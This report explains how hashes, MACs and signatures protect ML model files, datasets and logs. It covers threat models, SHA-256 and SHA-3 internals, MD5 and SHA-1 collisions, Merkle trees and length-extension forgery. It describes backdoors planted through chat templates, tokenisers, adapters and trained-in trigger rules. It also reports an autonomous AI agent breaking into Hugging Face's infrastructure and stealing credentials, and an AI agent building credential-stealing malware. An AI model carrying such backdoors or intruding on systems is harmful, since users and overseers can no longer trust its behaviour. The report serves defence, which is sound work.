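# Hashes, message authentication codes and digital signatures for protecting machine-learning models, datasets and logs

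## Models, datasets and logs as targets of tampering

Secure hashes, message authentication codes (MACs) and digital signatures are cryptographic tools for detecting changes to data. Software distributors, banks and web browsers have relied on them for decades. Machine-learning projects now apply them to trained models, the datasets used to develop them, and logs of how the models were built and what they did. In this report, an artefact is any file or set of files that a machine-learning project produces or relies on.

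The tools differ in their inputs and in who holds a key. A secure hash function uses no key and condenses data into a short, fixed-length digest. A MAC algorithm takes the data and a secret key shared by the maker and the verifier (the person or program that checks the data). A signature algorithm takes the data and a private key that only the maker holds. The verifier checks the resulting signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, makes the same distinctions.

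Models need hashes, message authentication codes and digital signatures more than most software does. A reviewer can read a program's source code and ask what a changed line does, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, notes that failures in AI systems are also often subtle and may show only over many interactions. Checking that the bytes on disk match those the maker released may be the only test of the weights that a user can run with little time or computation.

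### The files that make up a model

Suppose a lab publishes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At 2 bytes each, the weights fill 140 GB, which the lab splits into 30 files. It uploads these and a handful of small files to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. A hospital downloads all the files and runs the model on its own servers to summarise patient records. An attacker alters one of the 30 weight files somewhere between the lab and the hospital.

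These figures are close to those of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* page lists 7.06 × 10¹⁰ parameters, which take up 141.2 GB at 2 bytes each. A mirror of the model's predecessor, *Llama-3-1-70B-Instruct*, holds 141.1 GB. The attacker in the example replaces some 2-byte numbers with others of the same size, so the altered file keeps its name and length. The other 29 files are unchanged, and the model loads without an error.

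The small files deserve as much suspicion as the large ones. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists less than 20 MB of files other than the weights, about one byte in every 7,000 of the total. An index records which weights are in which file. An 873-byte configuration file describes the network's structure, and a 189-byte one holds default settings for generating text. The tokeniser files, which take up most of the 20 MB, determine how the software splits text into the units that the model processes.

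Tampering with a model's tokeniser, code or adapters can change what the model does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes several methods of attack: a manipulated tokeniser can split dangerous strings differently, a repository can include code that runs when someone loads the model, and a malicious adapter (a small add-on set of weights) can change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights.

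The chat template, a less obvious target, is a short program that wraps each user's message in the markers and instructions the model expects. Many publishers store it in the tokeniser's configuration file. The template runs on every call, so an attacker who edits it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input, without changing the weights or the training data, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes. At the hospital, an altered template might add an instruction whenever a record mentions a certain drug. The same paper reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that combines weights, tokeniser settings and template in one file. These files came from about 180,000 repositories and contained 3,130 distinct templates.

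An attacker can try to keep such an edit hidden. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) models an adversary who alters only wrappers, configuration files and metadata. The adversary wants a change that looks harmless in a comparison of versions, survives reformatting, and can be triggered only by the holder of a secret. A hospital that checked only its 30 weight files would miss the change.

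Datasets and logs have their own weak points. A training set often combines material from several providers, some of it hosted on websites the lab does not control, and its maker may keep adding to it. A log also grows, but its existing entries should never change. People use logs to reconstruct events, often after something has gone wrong, when somebody may have a motive to edit them.

### From training to deployment

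CoSAI divides the people who handle a model into producers, distributors and consumers. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a system for checking models and datasets as they load, uses similar roles but separates dataset providers from model providers. A different group has write access at each stage, though the roles overlap. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own notes becomes a producer, and a hub that converts the files to another format creates a new artefact with different bytes.

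| Stage | Artefacts | Who can write |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Raw and cleaned datasets | Dataset providers, the sites that host the data, the lab's data engineers |
| Training | Checkpoints (saved intermediate weights), configuration, training logs | Researchers and engineers with access to the cluster, and the jobs they start |
| Storage before release | Finished weights, tokeniser, chat template, evaluation logs | Lab staff with storage rights, administrators of the storage service |
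| Model hub | The published repository | Owners and members of the publishing account, the hub's operators, anyone with their credentials |
| Transit and mirrors | Copies of the repository | Mirror operators, whoever controls the network path |
| Deployment | The local copy, logs of use | The hospital's administrators, and software that runs with their rights |

An outsider can gain write access to a company's models on a hub by impersonating the company. Prompt Risk DB, a collection of attack case studies, describes a researcher who set up an organisation account on Hugging Face whose name appeared to match a real company's. Employees found the account, took it for the official one, joined, and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and overwrite all of them, and later embedded a remote-control program in a model.

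CoSAI warns that a malicious or compromised insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication. A signature made at publication would then cover the tampered version, and the hospital's check would pass. CoSAI therefore wants producers to sign as early as possible. It also wants consumers to verify as late as possible, ideally just before loading the weights from disk into memory. The signature doesn't protect against tampering before signing or after the last check.

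### Five adversaries

How well a check works depends on the adversary it has to stop. Five types of adversary cover most cases, and they differ mainly in what they can write to and which keys they hold.

Data can be corrupted by accident, such as when a disk fails, a cable picks up noise or a memory chip flips a bit. Even one flipped bit can do serious damage. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format for weights, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into a number above 10³⁶. Ordinary checksums, which involve no cryptography, often catch such accidents, but NIST warns against relying on them to detect deliberate changes. An attacker can choose changes that leave the checksum the same.

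A network or mirror attacker chooses what to change. The attacker either intercepts the connection between the hub and the hospital or runs a mirror that offers the same model with one weight file altered. Gan and Ghodsi also consider attacks on the connection from the provider to the hub. The attacker controls only what arrives by the compromised route, so if the hospital gets the correct digest from the lab another way, the altered file's digest will not match it.

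An attacker who controls the hub is in a much stronger position, because the hub often supplies both the file and the value to check it against. For example, Hugging Face's page *Llama-3-70B / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors* displays the digest of a 4.58 GB weight file next to the download. An attacker who can change both the file and the page can replace the digest with one that matches the altered file.

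According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the hub's production infrastructure in July 2026. It used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploads, one in a loader that runs code supplied with the dataset and one in the handling of a dataset's configuration. This let it run its own code on a Hugging Face machine. It then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

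Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. A user who wants to confirm that a particular model is unaltered still needs a reference value from outside the hub. The company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. If the intruder could have rewritten that log unnoticed, the reconstruction would have been unreliable.

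The insider who holds the verifier's keys works at the hospital or has broken into its systems, and can read every key that the checking software uses. Reading the key that checks a signature doesn't help the insider, because that key is already public. But a MAC uses the same key to make and check tags, the short values that a MAC algorithm outputs, so the insider can alter the weight file and compute a new tag that passes. A tag or signature that passes the check on data the key holder never approved is called a forgery.

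Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. They conclude that users should verify an artefact regularly, ideally before every use. In their threat model, they assume that the user's own verification software is sound. An insider who can replace that software doesn't need a forgery, because the replacement can report success whatever the state of the artefact.

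A dishonest publisher is the hardest case, because the files are harmful when released and nobody tampers with them afterward. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an example from November 2026, based on research by the security company JFrog. A new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model. Its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's code, which stole credentials. An AI agent had built the malware. A second upload five hours later contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. A valid signature from the account would have proved only that the files came from it.

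Scanners can, at least in principle, find malicious code that runs when a model is loaded. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that scanners and safe file formats deal only with such code, which leaves out behaviour that a publisher has trained into the weights. A hidden rule in the weights looks like any other ability of the model until a particular input triggers it. Hashes, MACs and signatures cannot stop a publisher from adding such a rule, but a signature can help to establish afterwards who released the model.

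### Integrity, authenticity, non-repudiation and freshness

Saying that a model is "verified" can mean several things, and a copy can have one of these properties without the next.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation since its creation, transmission or storage. NIST's online glossary also lists a definition, taken from US law, under which integrity includes authenticity and non-repudiation, but it is more useful to treat the three as separate properties. Suppose the hospital downloads a model from an impostor's account with a name much like the lab's. The copy has integrity because every byte matches what the impostor uploaded, but it is not authentic because the lab never made it.

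That copy lacks authenticity, which means that the data really comes from the party it appears to come from. NIST's glossary entry *Source authentication* gives "data-origin authentication" as another name for the process of establishing this. Suppose the lab and the hospital share a MAC key that nobody else has, and the model arrives with a valid tag. The hospital knows that it did not compute the tag itself, so it can rightly conclude that the lab did. A month later, the model gives dangerous advice and the lab denies having released that version. The hospital shows the tag to a judge, who cannot tell from it whether the lab released that version, because the hospital could have produced the same tag.

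Non-repudiation means that the maker of data cannot later deny having made it. A lab's signature can support this, since only the lab holds the private key. NIST's glossary also lists a broader sense, in which the recipient cannot deny having received the data either. Cryptographic non-repudiation falls short of the legal kind. The *Recommendation for Key Management* notes that a signature supplies evidence about the source, while a legal finding also draws on other elements. For instance, the lab might answer that a thief had used its key.

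Even a signature that the lab acknowledges does not guarantee freshness, meaning that the copy is the current one. Suppose the lab signs version 1 in January, discovers that it mishandles drug doses, and signs a corrected version 2 in March. An attacker who controls the hub can keep serving version 1 with its January signature. The files are unaltered and the lab acknowledges making them, but the hospital is running a model that the lab has withdrawn. Network protocol designers have long treated freshness as a separate matter. LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary* describes an internet protocol that always provides integrity and data-origin authentication, but offers protection against replay (the resending of old valid messages) only as an option.

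CoSAI writes that with model signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering the model is "completely eliminated". That is fair if the hospital checks the signature and did not get the public key from the same hub. However, signing does not stop the hub from withholding version 2.

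## Secure hashes: what a digest proves

Before the hospital loads the model, it can compute the digest of each downloaded file and compare it with a digest from the lab. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest is the same length for the 873-byte configuration file and a 4.67 GB weight file. Changing one weight changes about half of the digest's bits.

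Files far outnumber digests, so many different files must share each digest. A hash function is secure if nobody can find two files with the same digest using a feasible amount of computation. Whether a function meets this standard depends on the state of research, and researchers have found such pairs for two functions that were once standard.

### Three kinds of resistance

Write H(x) for the digest of a file x. Cryptographers distinguish three properties:

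- **Preimage resistance:** given only a digest y, nobody can feasibly find a file x with H(x) = y.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given a file x, nobody can feasibly find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different files x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′).

Finding a collision is much easier than finding a second preimage, because the attacker chooses both files and can try variants of each until two have the same digest, rather than having to match the digest of a file somebody else chose. Anyone who can find second preimages can also find collisions, by picking any file and finding another with the same digest. So a collision-resistant function is also second-preimage resistant, but the reverse does not hold. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), which defines SHA-256 and related functions, calls a function secure if it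 is infeasible to find either preimages or collisions.

Preimage resistance matters when the data is secret. Suppose the lab publishes the digest of a private test set to show later that it never changed the questions. Readers cannot work back from the digest to the questions, but they can still test guesses. If the hidden data were a single log entry reading "approved" or "rejected", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the data before hashing, and to keep that value secret until the lab releases the data.

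### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

Checksums also condense a file into a short value, but an attacker can alter the file and keep its checksum the same. *Crypto for Integrity* (2026), a set of Pomona College lecture slides, includes an exercise about a function that splits data into 4-byte pieces and combines them with XOR. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Flipping a bit in one piece therefore flips the same bit of the result, and flipping that bit in any other piece flips it back. An attacker can change one model weight and restore the checksum by changing another.

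The cyclic redundancy check (CRC), common in network hardware and archive formats, is better at detecting accidental errors but no better at detecting deliberate changes. It treats the file as a polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1, divides it by a fixed polynomial, and keeps the remainder. For files of a given length, flipping a particular bit changes the CRC in the same way whatever the rest of the file contains, and the effects of several flips combine by XOR.

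After making a harmful edit to a weight file, an attacker can restore the file's original 32-bit CRC by flipping the lowest bits of some other weights. To find which bits to flip, the attacker picks 64 weights and solves 32 linear equations in 64 unknowns, each 1 if that weight's bit is flipped and 0 if not. There is almost always a solution, and a laptop finds it in well under a second. In bfloat16, each flip changes its weight by less than 1%, so the repair hardly affects the model. In a secure hash function, by contrast, the effect of a flipped bit depends on the other bits in a way that nobody knows how to simplify.

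### The birthday bound

Even a perfect hash function has collisions that brute force could find, and the length of the digest determines how much work that takes. Suppose an attacker hashes q different files, and each digest is equally likely to be any of the N = 2^n possible values. The probability that all q digests differ is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (q − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−q(q−1)/2N),

because 1 − x is close to e^(−x) when x is small. Setting this equal to one half gives q ≈ 1.18 × √N, or 1.18 × 2^(n/2).

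The name comes from the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The chance of a match depends on the number of pairs, and 23 people form 253 pairs. Matching one particular file is like finding someone with your own birthday. Each candidate has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching, so the search takes about 2^n trials on average.

For SHA-256, the collision search takes about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, trials. A billion machines, each computing a trillion digests a second, would need about 11 billion years. Finding a preimage by brute force would take about 2^256 trials, 2^128 times as many.

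The attacker can save memory by not storing every digest. Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026), in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, describe a search method due to van Oorschot and Wiener. Each machine walks through a sequence of values by repeatedly hashing its last output, and it stores only values with a distinctive ending, such as a run of zeros. If two walks hit the same value, they continue identically and reach the same stored value. The attacker then retraces both walks to find where they met.

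The bound also shows why shortening a digest is dangerous. A user who compares only the first eight hexadecimal characters checks just 32 bits. An outsider needs about 4 billion trials to match those bits of a given file's digest, which takes a modern computer very little time if the file is small. Somebody who controls both files needs only about 77,000 trials for an even chance of a match.

### How SHA-256 chains its blocks

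SHA-256 belongs to the SHA-2 family. It works through a file in blocks of 512 bits (64 bytes) and carries a 256-bit chaining value from each block to the next:

1. **Padding.** The software appends a 1 bit, then enough 0 bits to leave exactly 64 bits free in the last block, and then the file's length as a 64-bit number. In NIST's example, the message "abc" is 24 bits long, so it gets a 1, 423 zeros and the number 24, which fills one block.
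2. **Splitting.** The padded file becomes N blocks, m₁ to m_N. A 4.67 GB weight file makes about 73 million of them.
3. **Starting value.** The initial chaining value h₀ is eight fixed 32-bit words, taken from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. An origin like this leaves a designer little room to hide a weakness in the constants.
4. **Compression.** A compression function f computes each new chaining value from the old one and the next block: hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ).
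5. **Output.** The last chaining value, h_N, is the digest.

The compression function f first expands the block's 16 words to 64 by the rule W_t = σ₁(W_{t−2}) + W_{t−7} + σ₀(W_{t−15}) + W_{t−16}, where σ₀ and σ₁ each XOR together three rotated or shifted copies of a word, so a change to one word of the block spreads to many later words. It then runs 64 steps, each of which mixes one expanded word and one constant into eight working words, using rotations, bitwise logic and addition modulo 2^32. Finally, f adds the old chaining value to the result. Anyone who knows the block can reverse the 64 steps, so without that final addition an attacker could start from a chosen digest and work backwards through the file.

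SHA-2, SHA-1 and MD5 all use this design, called the Merkle–Damgård construction after Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård, who showed that chaining preserves collision resistance. Suppose two different files have the same digest. If their lengths differ, their final blocks also differ, because those contain the lengths, so the last calls to f are a collision in f. If the lengths are equal, the inputs to the last calls either differ, which is again a collision in f, or match, and the same comparison applies one block earlier. Because the files differ somewhere, working backwards must eventually reach a collision in f. Cryptanalysts can therefore concentrate on the compression function.

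Chaining has two side effects. An attacker who knows a digest can continue the chain from it, which matters when someone combines a hash with a secret key. Long files are also slightly easier to match, because hashing them produces many chaining values and an attacker can aim for any of them. NIST's *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) gives SHA-256's second-preimage strength as 256 − log₂(number of blocks) bits. For the 4.67 GB file that is about 230 bits, so the reduction makes no practical difference.

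### How SHA-3 differs

NIST chose the design of SHA-3 through a public competition, as an alternative to SHA-2 rather than a replacement. The two are built on different principles, so an advance in attacking one would not necessarily help against the other. SHA-3 uses a sponge construction, which absorbs the input into a large internal state and then squeezes the digest out, instead of a compression function like SHA-2's.

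SHA3-256 starts with a state of 1,600 zero bits. The software adds a short suffix and padding to the file and splits the result into blocks of 1,088 bits (136 bytes). It XORs each block into the first 1,088 bits of the state, then scrambles all 1,600 bits with a fixed permutation of 24 rounds. After the last block, the first 256 bits of the state are the digest.

The remaining 512 bits of the state, called the capacity, never take in file data directly and never appear in the output. Anyone who knows the whole state can reverse the permutation, but the digest reveals only 256 of the state's 1,600 bits. Keeping the rest hidden also removes both side effects of chaining. An attacker cannot continue from a digest alone, and NIST rates SHA3-256 at the full 256 bits of second-preimage strength for files of any length. Its collision strength is 128 bits, the same as SHA-256's, because the birthday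 bound applies to both.

### How much margin SHA-256 has left

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant. Confidence in it comes from failed attacks, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer than its 64 steps. According to Porechna and colleagues, collision attacks had reached 24 steps by 2008 and later 31, where they stayed for more than a decade. Progress was rapid in 2026, when researchers produced actual colliding files for 36 steps. Porechna and colleagues' own attack on 39 steps would take the equivalent of about 2^98.7 compressions. They have tested its components, but nobody has run it in full, and it relies on some assumptions that cannot be checked at that scale. Preimage attacks reach fewer steps. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) covers less than a third of the 64.

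The 39-step attack grew out of entries that participants in a public contest wrote with AI coding agents. Whether AI will go much further here is disputed. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) discussed an AI-found attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher, and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger. He wrote this in July, before the contest, and such evidence could soon be out of date. Still, the full SHA-256 has 25 more steps than the best attack covers, and Porechna and colleagues themselves describe the margin as substantial.

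In December, The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) linked the two companies' findings to a warning from the US National Security Agency, but reported that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. This is indirectly reassuring about hashes, because one of those standards builds its signatures entirely from SHA-2 or SHA-3 functions. A project can prepare for a weakness in its hash function with little effort by storing the function's name next to every digest, which makes a later switch easier.

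### The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1

Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. Its digest is 128 bits long, so a brute-force search for a collision would take about 2^64 trials. Researchers broke its collision resistance between 2004 and 2008, and finding a collision now takes seconds, according to Pomona College.

SHA-1 lasted longer. Its digest has 160 bits, which gives a birthday bound of 2^80. A theoretical attack appeared in 2004, but an actual collision came only in 2017, in *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* by Stevens, Bursztein, Karpman and colleagues. They chose the shared beginning of their two files so that an attacker could make two different PDF documents with the same digest. The computation took more than 9 quintillion evaluations of SHA-1, according to Krzyzanowski's lecture slides *Security in Distributed Systems* (2023).

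In an ordinary collision attack, the two files start with the same bytes, then differ in a run of random-looking bytes over which the attacker has little control. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different beginnings, P and P′, and computes endings M and M′ such that H(P followed by M) = H(P′ followed by M′). Leurent and Peyrin (2019), in *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions*, explain that chosen-prefix collisions are usually much harder to produce but do far more practical damage. Researchers used them against MD5 to create a rogue certificate authority, which could pose as one of the organisations that vouch for websites' keys.

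The same pair, Leurent and Peyrin, later carried out the attack on SHA-1. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* estimates that an ordinary collision takes about 2^61.2 SHA-1 computations, or $11,000 in rented graphics cards, and a chosen-prefix collision about 2^63.4, or $45,000. The pair actually paid $75,000 to run 900 consumer cards for two months, partly because prices were higher then and partly because they lost some time in preparation.

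Publishing both an MD5 and a SHA-1 digest helps less than one might expect. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that creating two files that match in both would cost about $720,000. The table compares the functions for the hospital's 4.67 GB weight file.

| Function | Brute-force collision | Best known collision attack | Second preimage for the weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2^64 | Seconds | No practical attack |
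| SHA-1 | 2^80 | 2^61.2, about $11,000 | About 2^134 |
| SHA-256 | 2^128 | None on the full function | About 2^230 |
| SHA3-256 | 2^128 | None on the full function | 2^256 |

NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013, but SHA-1 still appears in the current edition of NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), which NIST decided in 2023 to revise. Git, the version-control system behind many model repositories, was also originally built on SHA-1.

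### Honest and dishonest publishers

If the lab is honest, made every byte of the weight file itself, and computed the digest before release, an attacker who runs a mirror must find a different file with the same digest, called a second preimage. Even MD5 would probably stop this attacker. Developers who consider MD5 good enough for checking downloads are right in this narrow case.

The conclusion fails when someone dishonest helps make the file. A publisher could prepare two versions of a model with the same digest, one benign and one harmful. The publisher sends the benign version to an outside auditor, who tests it and publishes a favourable report containing the digest. The hospital receives the harmful version, computes its digest, and finds that it matches the one in the report. Producing such a pair costs almost nothing with MD5 and about as much as a car with SHA-1, but nobody knows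 how to do it with SHA-256.

The publisher also has to hide the random-looking bytes that make the digests agree. Leurent and Peyrin's collision needed about ten 64-byte blocks, which would take up the space of about 320 weights in a model of 70 billion. A publisher could put them in a group of weights that the model never uses. The two files can differ freely before those blocks. The chaining values agree after them, so the digests match as long as the rest of the two files is identical. If the repository included code, an ordinary collision would be enough, since a script could read one of the differing bytes and act differently depending on its value.

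An honest publisher can fall victim too. Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated their attack by making two identity certificates with the same SHA-1 digest for PGP, an email encryption system in which users sign one another's keys. One certificate contained the attacker's name and picture, and the other contained the victim's name. An honest third party who signed the attacker's certificate would have produced a signature that was also valid for the one in the victim's name. The attacker could then sign documents as the victim.

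Machine-learning projects take in a lot of outside material, so the same thing could happen to them. A contributor might give the lab a harmless dataset file, wait for the lab to inspect it and publish its digest, and then serve a harmful file with the same digest to everyone who downloads it. Only a collision-resistant hash function prevents this. A lab can seldom be sure that no outsider influenced any of its files, so it should use SHA-256 or SHA-3 for all of them.

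### From a matching digest to the publisher

People often reason that the digest matches, so the file is the publisher's. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The hospital's software computed the digest correctly, from the same bytes that it will load.
2. The result equals the reference digest.
3. Nobody can produce a different file with that digest.
4. The reference digest is the one the publisher computed for this file.

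The premise about computation fails if someone swaps the file after it is checked but before it is loaded, or has tampered with the checking software. The premise about equality can easily fail when people compare the digests by eye, especially if they compare only the first few characters. Whether anyone can produce a second file with the same digest depends on the hash function and on who made the first file. Together, these three premises show only that the hospital has the same file that somebody hashed to get the reference digest. The fourth premise is needed to link that file to the publisher.

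That premise is also the easiest to attack. Krzyzanowski points out that because hashing needs no key, an attacker can create a new message, hash it, and replace the old digest. A hub that supplies both a file and its digest has this weakness. The digest still catches damaged or incomplete downloads, but a longer digest or a stronger hash function would not stop an attacker who can change both the file and the digest.

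The hospital can fix this by pinning the digest, which means obtaining it through another channel, storing it where the hub cannot change it, and having software reject any file that doesn't match. The pinned digest becomes a trust anchor, a value that the verifier accepts without further proof. The other channel could be the lab's website, a contract, or a phone call to someone the hospital knows at the lab, but the attacker must not control it too. The website would add no protection if the lab managed it with the same stolen password as its hub account.

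If the hospital has no other channel, it can pin the digest of its first download. This reveals any later change, though it cannot show that the first copy was genuine. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a user with older digests could have checked whether a model had changed without relying on the company's investigation.

A pin has to identify exact bytes. A model name or the label "latest version" can point to different files from one day to the next. A Git commit identifier fixes the content, but only as securely as SHA-1 allows, unless the repository uses Git's newer SHA-256 format. Pinning also doesn't show whether a version is current. The digest of a withdrawn version still matches, so the hospital has to learn of a correction some other way.

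The model in the example has 30 weight files and several small ones, all of which need checking. The lab can list each file and its digest in a manifest, so the hospital needs to pin only the manifest's 32-byte digest. Changing any file changes its entry, and therefore the manifest's digest.

### Merkle trees

With a manifest, the hospital must hash a whole 4.67 GB file before it can trust any part of it. A Merkle tree, also invented by Ralph Merkle, lets the hospital check a small piece without hashing the rest. It is a tree of digests whose top value, the root, commits to every block of data beneath it.

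To build a hash tree for the model, the lab treats the 140 GB of weights as one sequence and cuts it into about 133,500 blocks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). The lab hashes each block, joins the digests in neighbouring pairs, and hashes each pair to get about 66,750 new digests. It repeats the pairing and hashing, moving any leftover digest up unchanged, until one digest remains. Since 133,500 lies between 2^17 and 2^18, this takes 18 rounds, so the tree is 18 levels deep.

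The hospital pins the root. Suppose it then wants to check the sixth block without hashing the other 140 GB. The hub, or anyone else who has the tree, sends an inclusion proof: the digests that the hospital needs in order to recompute the root from that block. It uses them as follows:

1. Hash block 6.
2. Join the result to the digest of block 5, which goes on the left, and hash the pair.
3. Join that result to the digest covering blocks 7 and 8, on the right, and hash again.
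4. Join that to the digest covering blocks 1 to 4, on the left, and hash again.
5. Continue upwards until all 18 digests are in, and compare the result with the pinned root.

Eighteen digests of 32 bytes make a proof of 576 bytes, about 0.05% of the size of the block. The hospital doesn't have to trust the sender, because to get a false block accepted, the sender would have to find a different input with the same digest at some level of the tree. This would require a second preimage if the lab built the tree honestly from its own data, but a collision would be enough if the builder was dishonest.

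The verifier also needs to know the hash function, the block size and the number of blocks. Splitting the same weights into 4 MiB blocks would give a different root, and neither root equals the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the data. Swapping two different blocks also changes the root.

The tree has a weakness if the verifier accepts blocks of any size. Each digest above the bottom level is the hash of two digests joined together, 64 bytes in all. An attacker could present those 64 bytes as a block of data, with a shortened proof that leads to the correct root. Designers prevent this by adding one prefix to data blocks and a different one to pairs of digests before hashing. NIST left room in SHA-3 for a similar separation, to support tree hashing in future standards.

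To check the whole model, the hospital can rebuild the tree from a list of all the block digests and compare its root with the pinned one. The list takes up 4.3 MB, whereas inclusion proofs for every block would take up about 77 MB. On a machine with many processor cores, a tree is quicker to compute than a single SHA-256 digest because the cores can hash separate blocks at the same time, while each step of SHA-256 has to wait for the one before.

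Checking only a random sample of blocks saves more time and can detect widespread damage, but it will probably miss a single block altered by an attacker. If the hospital checks 100 of 133,500 blocks, its chance of picking the altered one is less than 0.1%.

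## Message authentication codes: what a shared secret key adds

A pinned digest matches only one version of a model, so the hospital needs a new digest through a safe channel whenever the lab releases a correction. With a MAC, the lab and the hospital need a safe channel only once, to agree on a secret key. After that, the lab can upload each new version to the hub with its tag. Someone who takes over the hub can replace the tag, but cannot compute a valid one for a different file without the key.

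A MAC consists of three algorithms. The first generates a random key K. The second computes a tag t = MAC(K, M) from the key and the data M. The third takes the key, the data and a tag, and accepts or rejects the tag, usually by recomputing the tag and comparing the two.

If the software comparing a received tag with the correct one stops at the first wrong byte, it takes slightly longer to reject a tag whose first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure those delays can find a 16-byte tag one byte at a time, with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses. Good implementations prevent this by taking the same time wherever the bytes differ.

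### The forgery game

Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk (1996), in *Keying Hash Functions for Message Authentication*, define security by a game between an attacker and someone who holds the key:

1. The key holder picks a random key K and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker chooses some data and receives its tag, then chooses more data in the light of that answer, and so on for up to q requests.
3. The attacker outputs data M, different from everything in the requests, with a tag t.
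4. The attacker wins if t is the correct tag for M.

For given limits on computing time, number of requests and length of data, a MAC is secure if no attacker within those limits wins with probability above some small ε.

In practice, an attacker can sometimes choose the data that gets tagged, as the game allows. For example, if a lab tags every dataset file it stores, an outside contributor can get a tag on any file by submitting it. The attacker wins the game even if M is gibberish, so a MAC that prevents this also prevents an attacker from forging a tag for a working model.

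The game doesn't cover replay, because M has to be new. An attacker who resends version 1 of the hospital's model with its genuine January tag has not produced a forgery. The lab can include a version number in the tagged data, but the hospital still has to know which number to expect.

An attacker can always guess. If a tag has λ bits, N different guesses for the same data succeed with probability N/2^λ.

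| Guesses | Chance with a 32-bit tag | Chance with a 128-bit tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 1 million | 1 in 4,295 | 1 in 3.4 × 10^32 |
| 4.3 billion | Certain | 1 in 7.9 × 10^28 |

An attacker without the key can test a guessed tag only by submitting it to a verifier, which can count failures. At a million guesses a second, the attacker would find a valid 32-bit tag in at most 72 minutes. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST draft, set a minimum of 32 bits and ask for a careful risk analysis below 64. They also want any application that shortens tags to retire a key after a set number of failures. With 64-bit tags and a tolerated forgery chance of 2^−40, the limit is 2^24 failures, or about 17 million. A model file has room for a full-length tag, so a lab has little reason to shorten it.

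### Why hashing the key and then the data fails

The obvious MAC construction t = SHA-256(K ‖ M), which hashes the key joined (‖) to the front of the data, is insecure because anyone who has a SHA-256 digest can continue the chain from it.

Suppose the key is 32 bytes long and the lab uses this method to tag a 3,000-byte manifest M. An attacker who controls the hub but does not know K can add to the manifest as follows:

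1. Work out the padding. The key and manifest together make 3,032 bytes, so SHA-256 added 40 bytes, P, to fill exactly 48 blocks. P consists of a 1 bit, zeros and the length in bits, 24,256. None of this depends on the key's value.
2. Write some extra text S, such as a line that lists a malicious adapter and its digest.
3. Start SHA-256 from the chaining value t instead of its usual starting value, and hash S. In the final padding, give the length as 3,072 bytes plus the length of S.
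4. The result is t′ = SHA-256(K ‖ M ‖ P ‖ S), which is the correct tag for the longer manifest M ‖ P ‖ S.

With this length-extension attack, an attacker wins the forgery game after a single request. An attacker who doesn't know the key's length can try every plausible one. The 40 bytes of padding stay in the middle of the manifest. A strict parser would reject them, but one that skips lines it cannot parse would go on to load the adapter.

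In the Cryptopals programming exercise *Break a SHA-1 keyed MAC using length extension*, readers use the attack to add ";admin=true" to a string of website settings. Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo had used the same attack on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose programming interface relied on MD5. Rizzo's advisory, *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others* (2009), listed Vimeo and Scribd among other sites that might be vulnerable.

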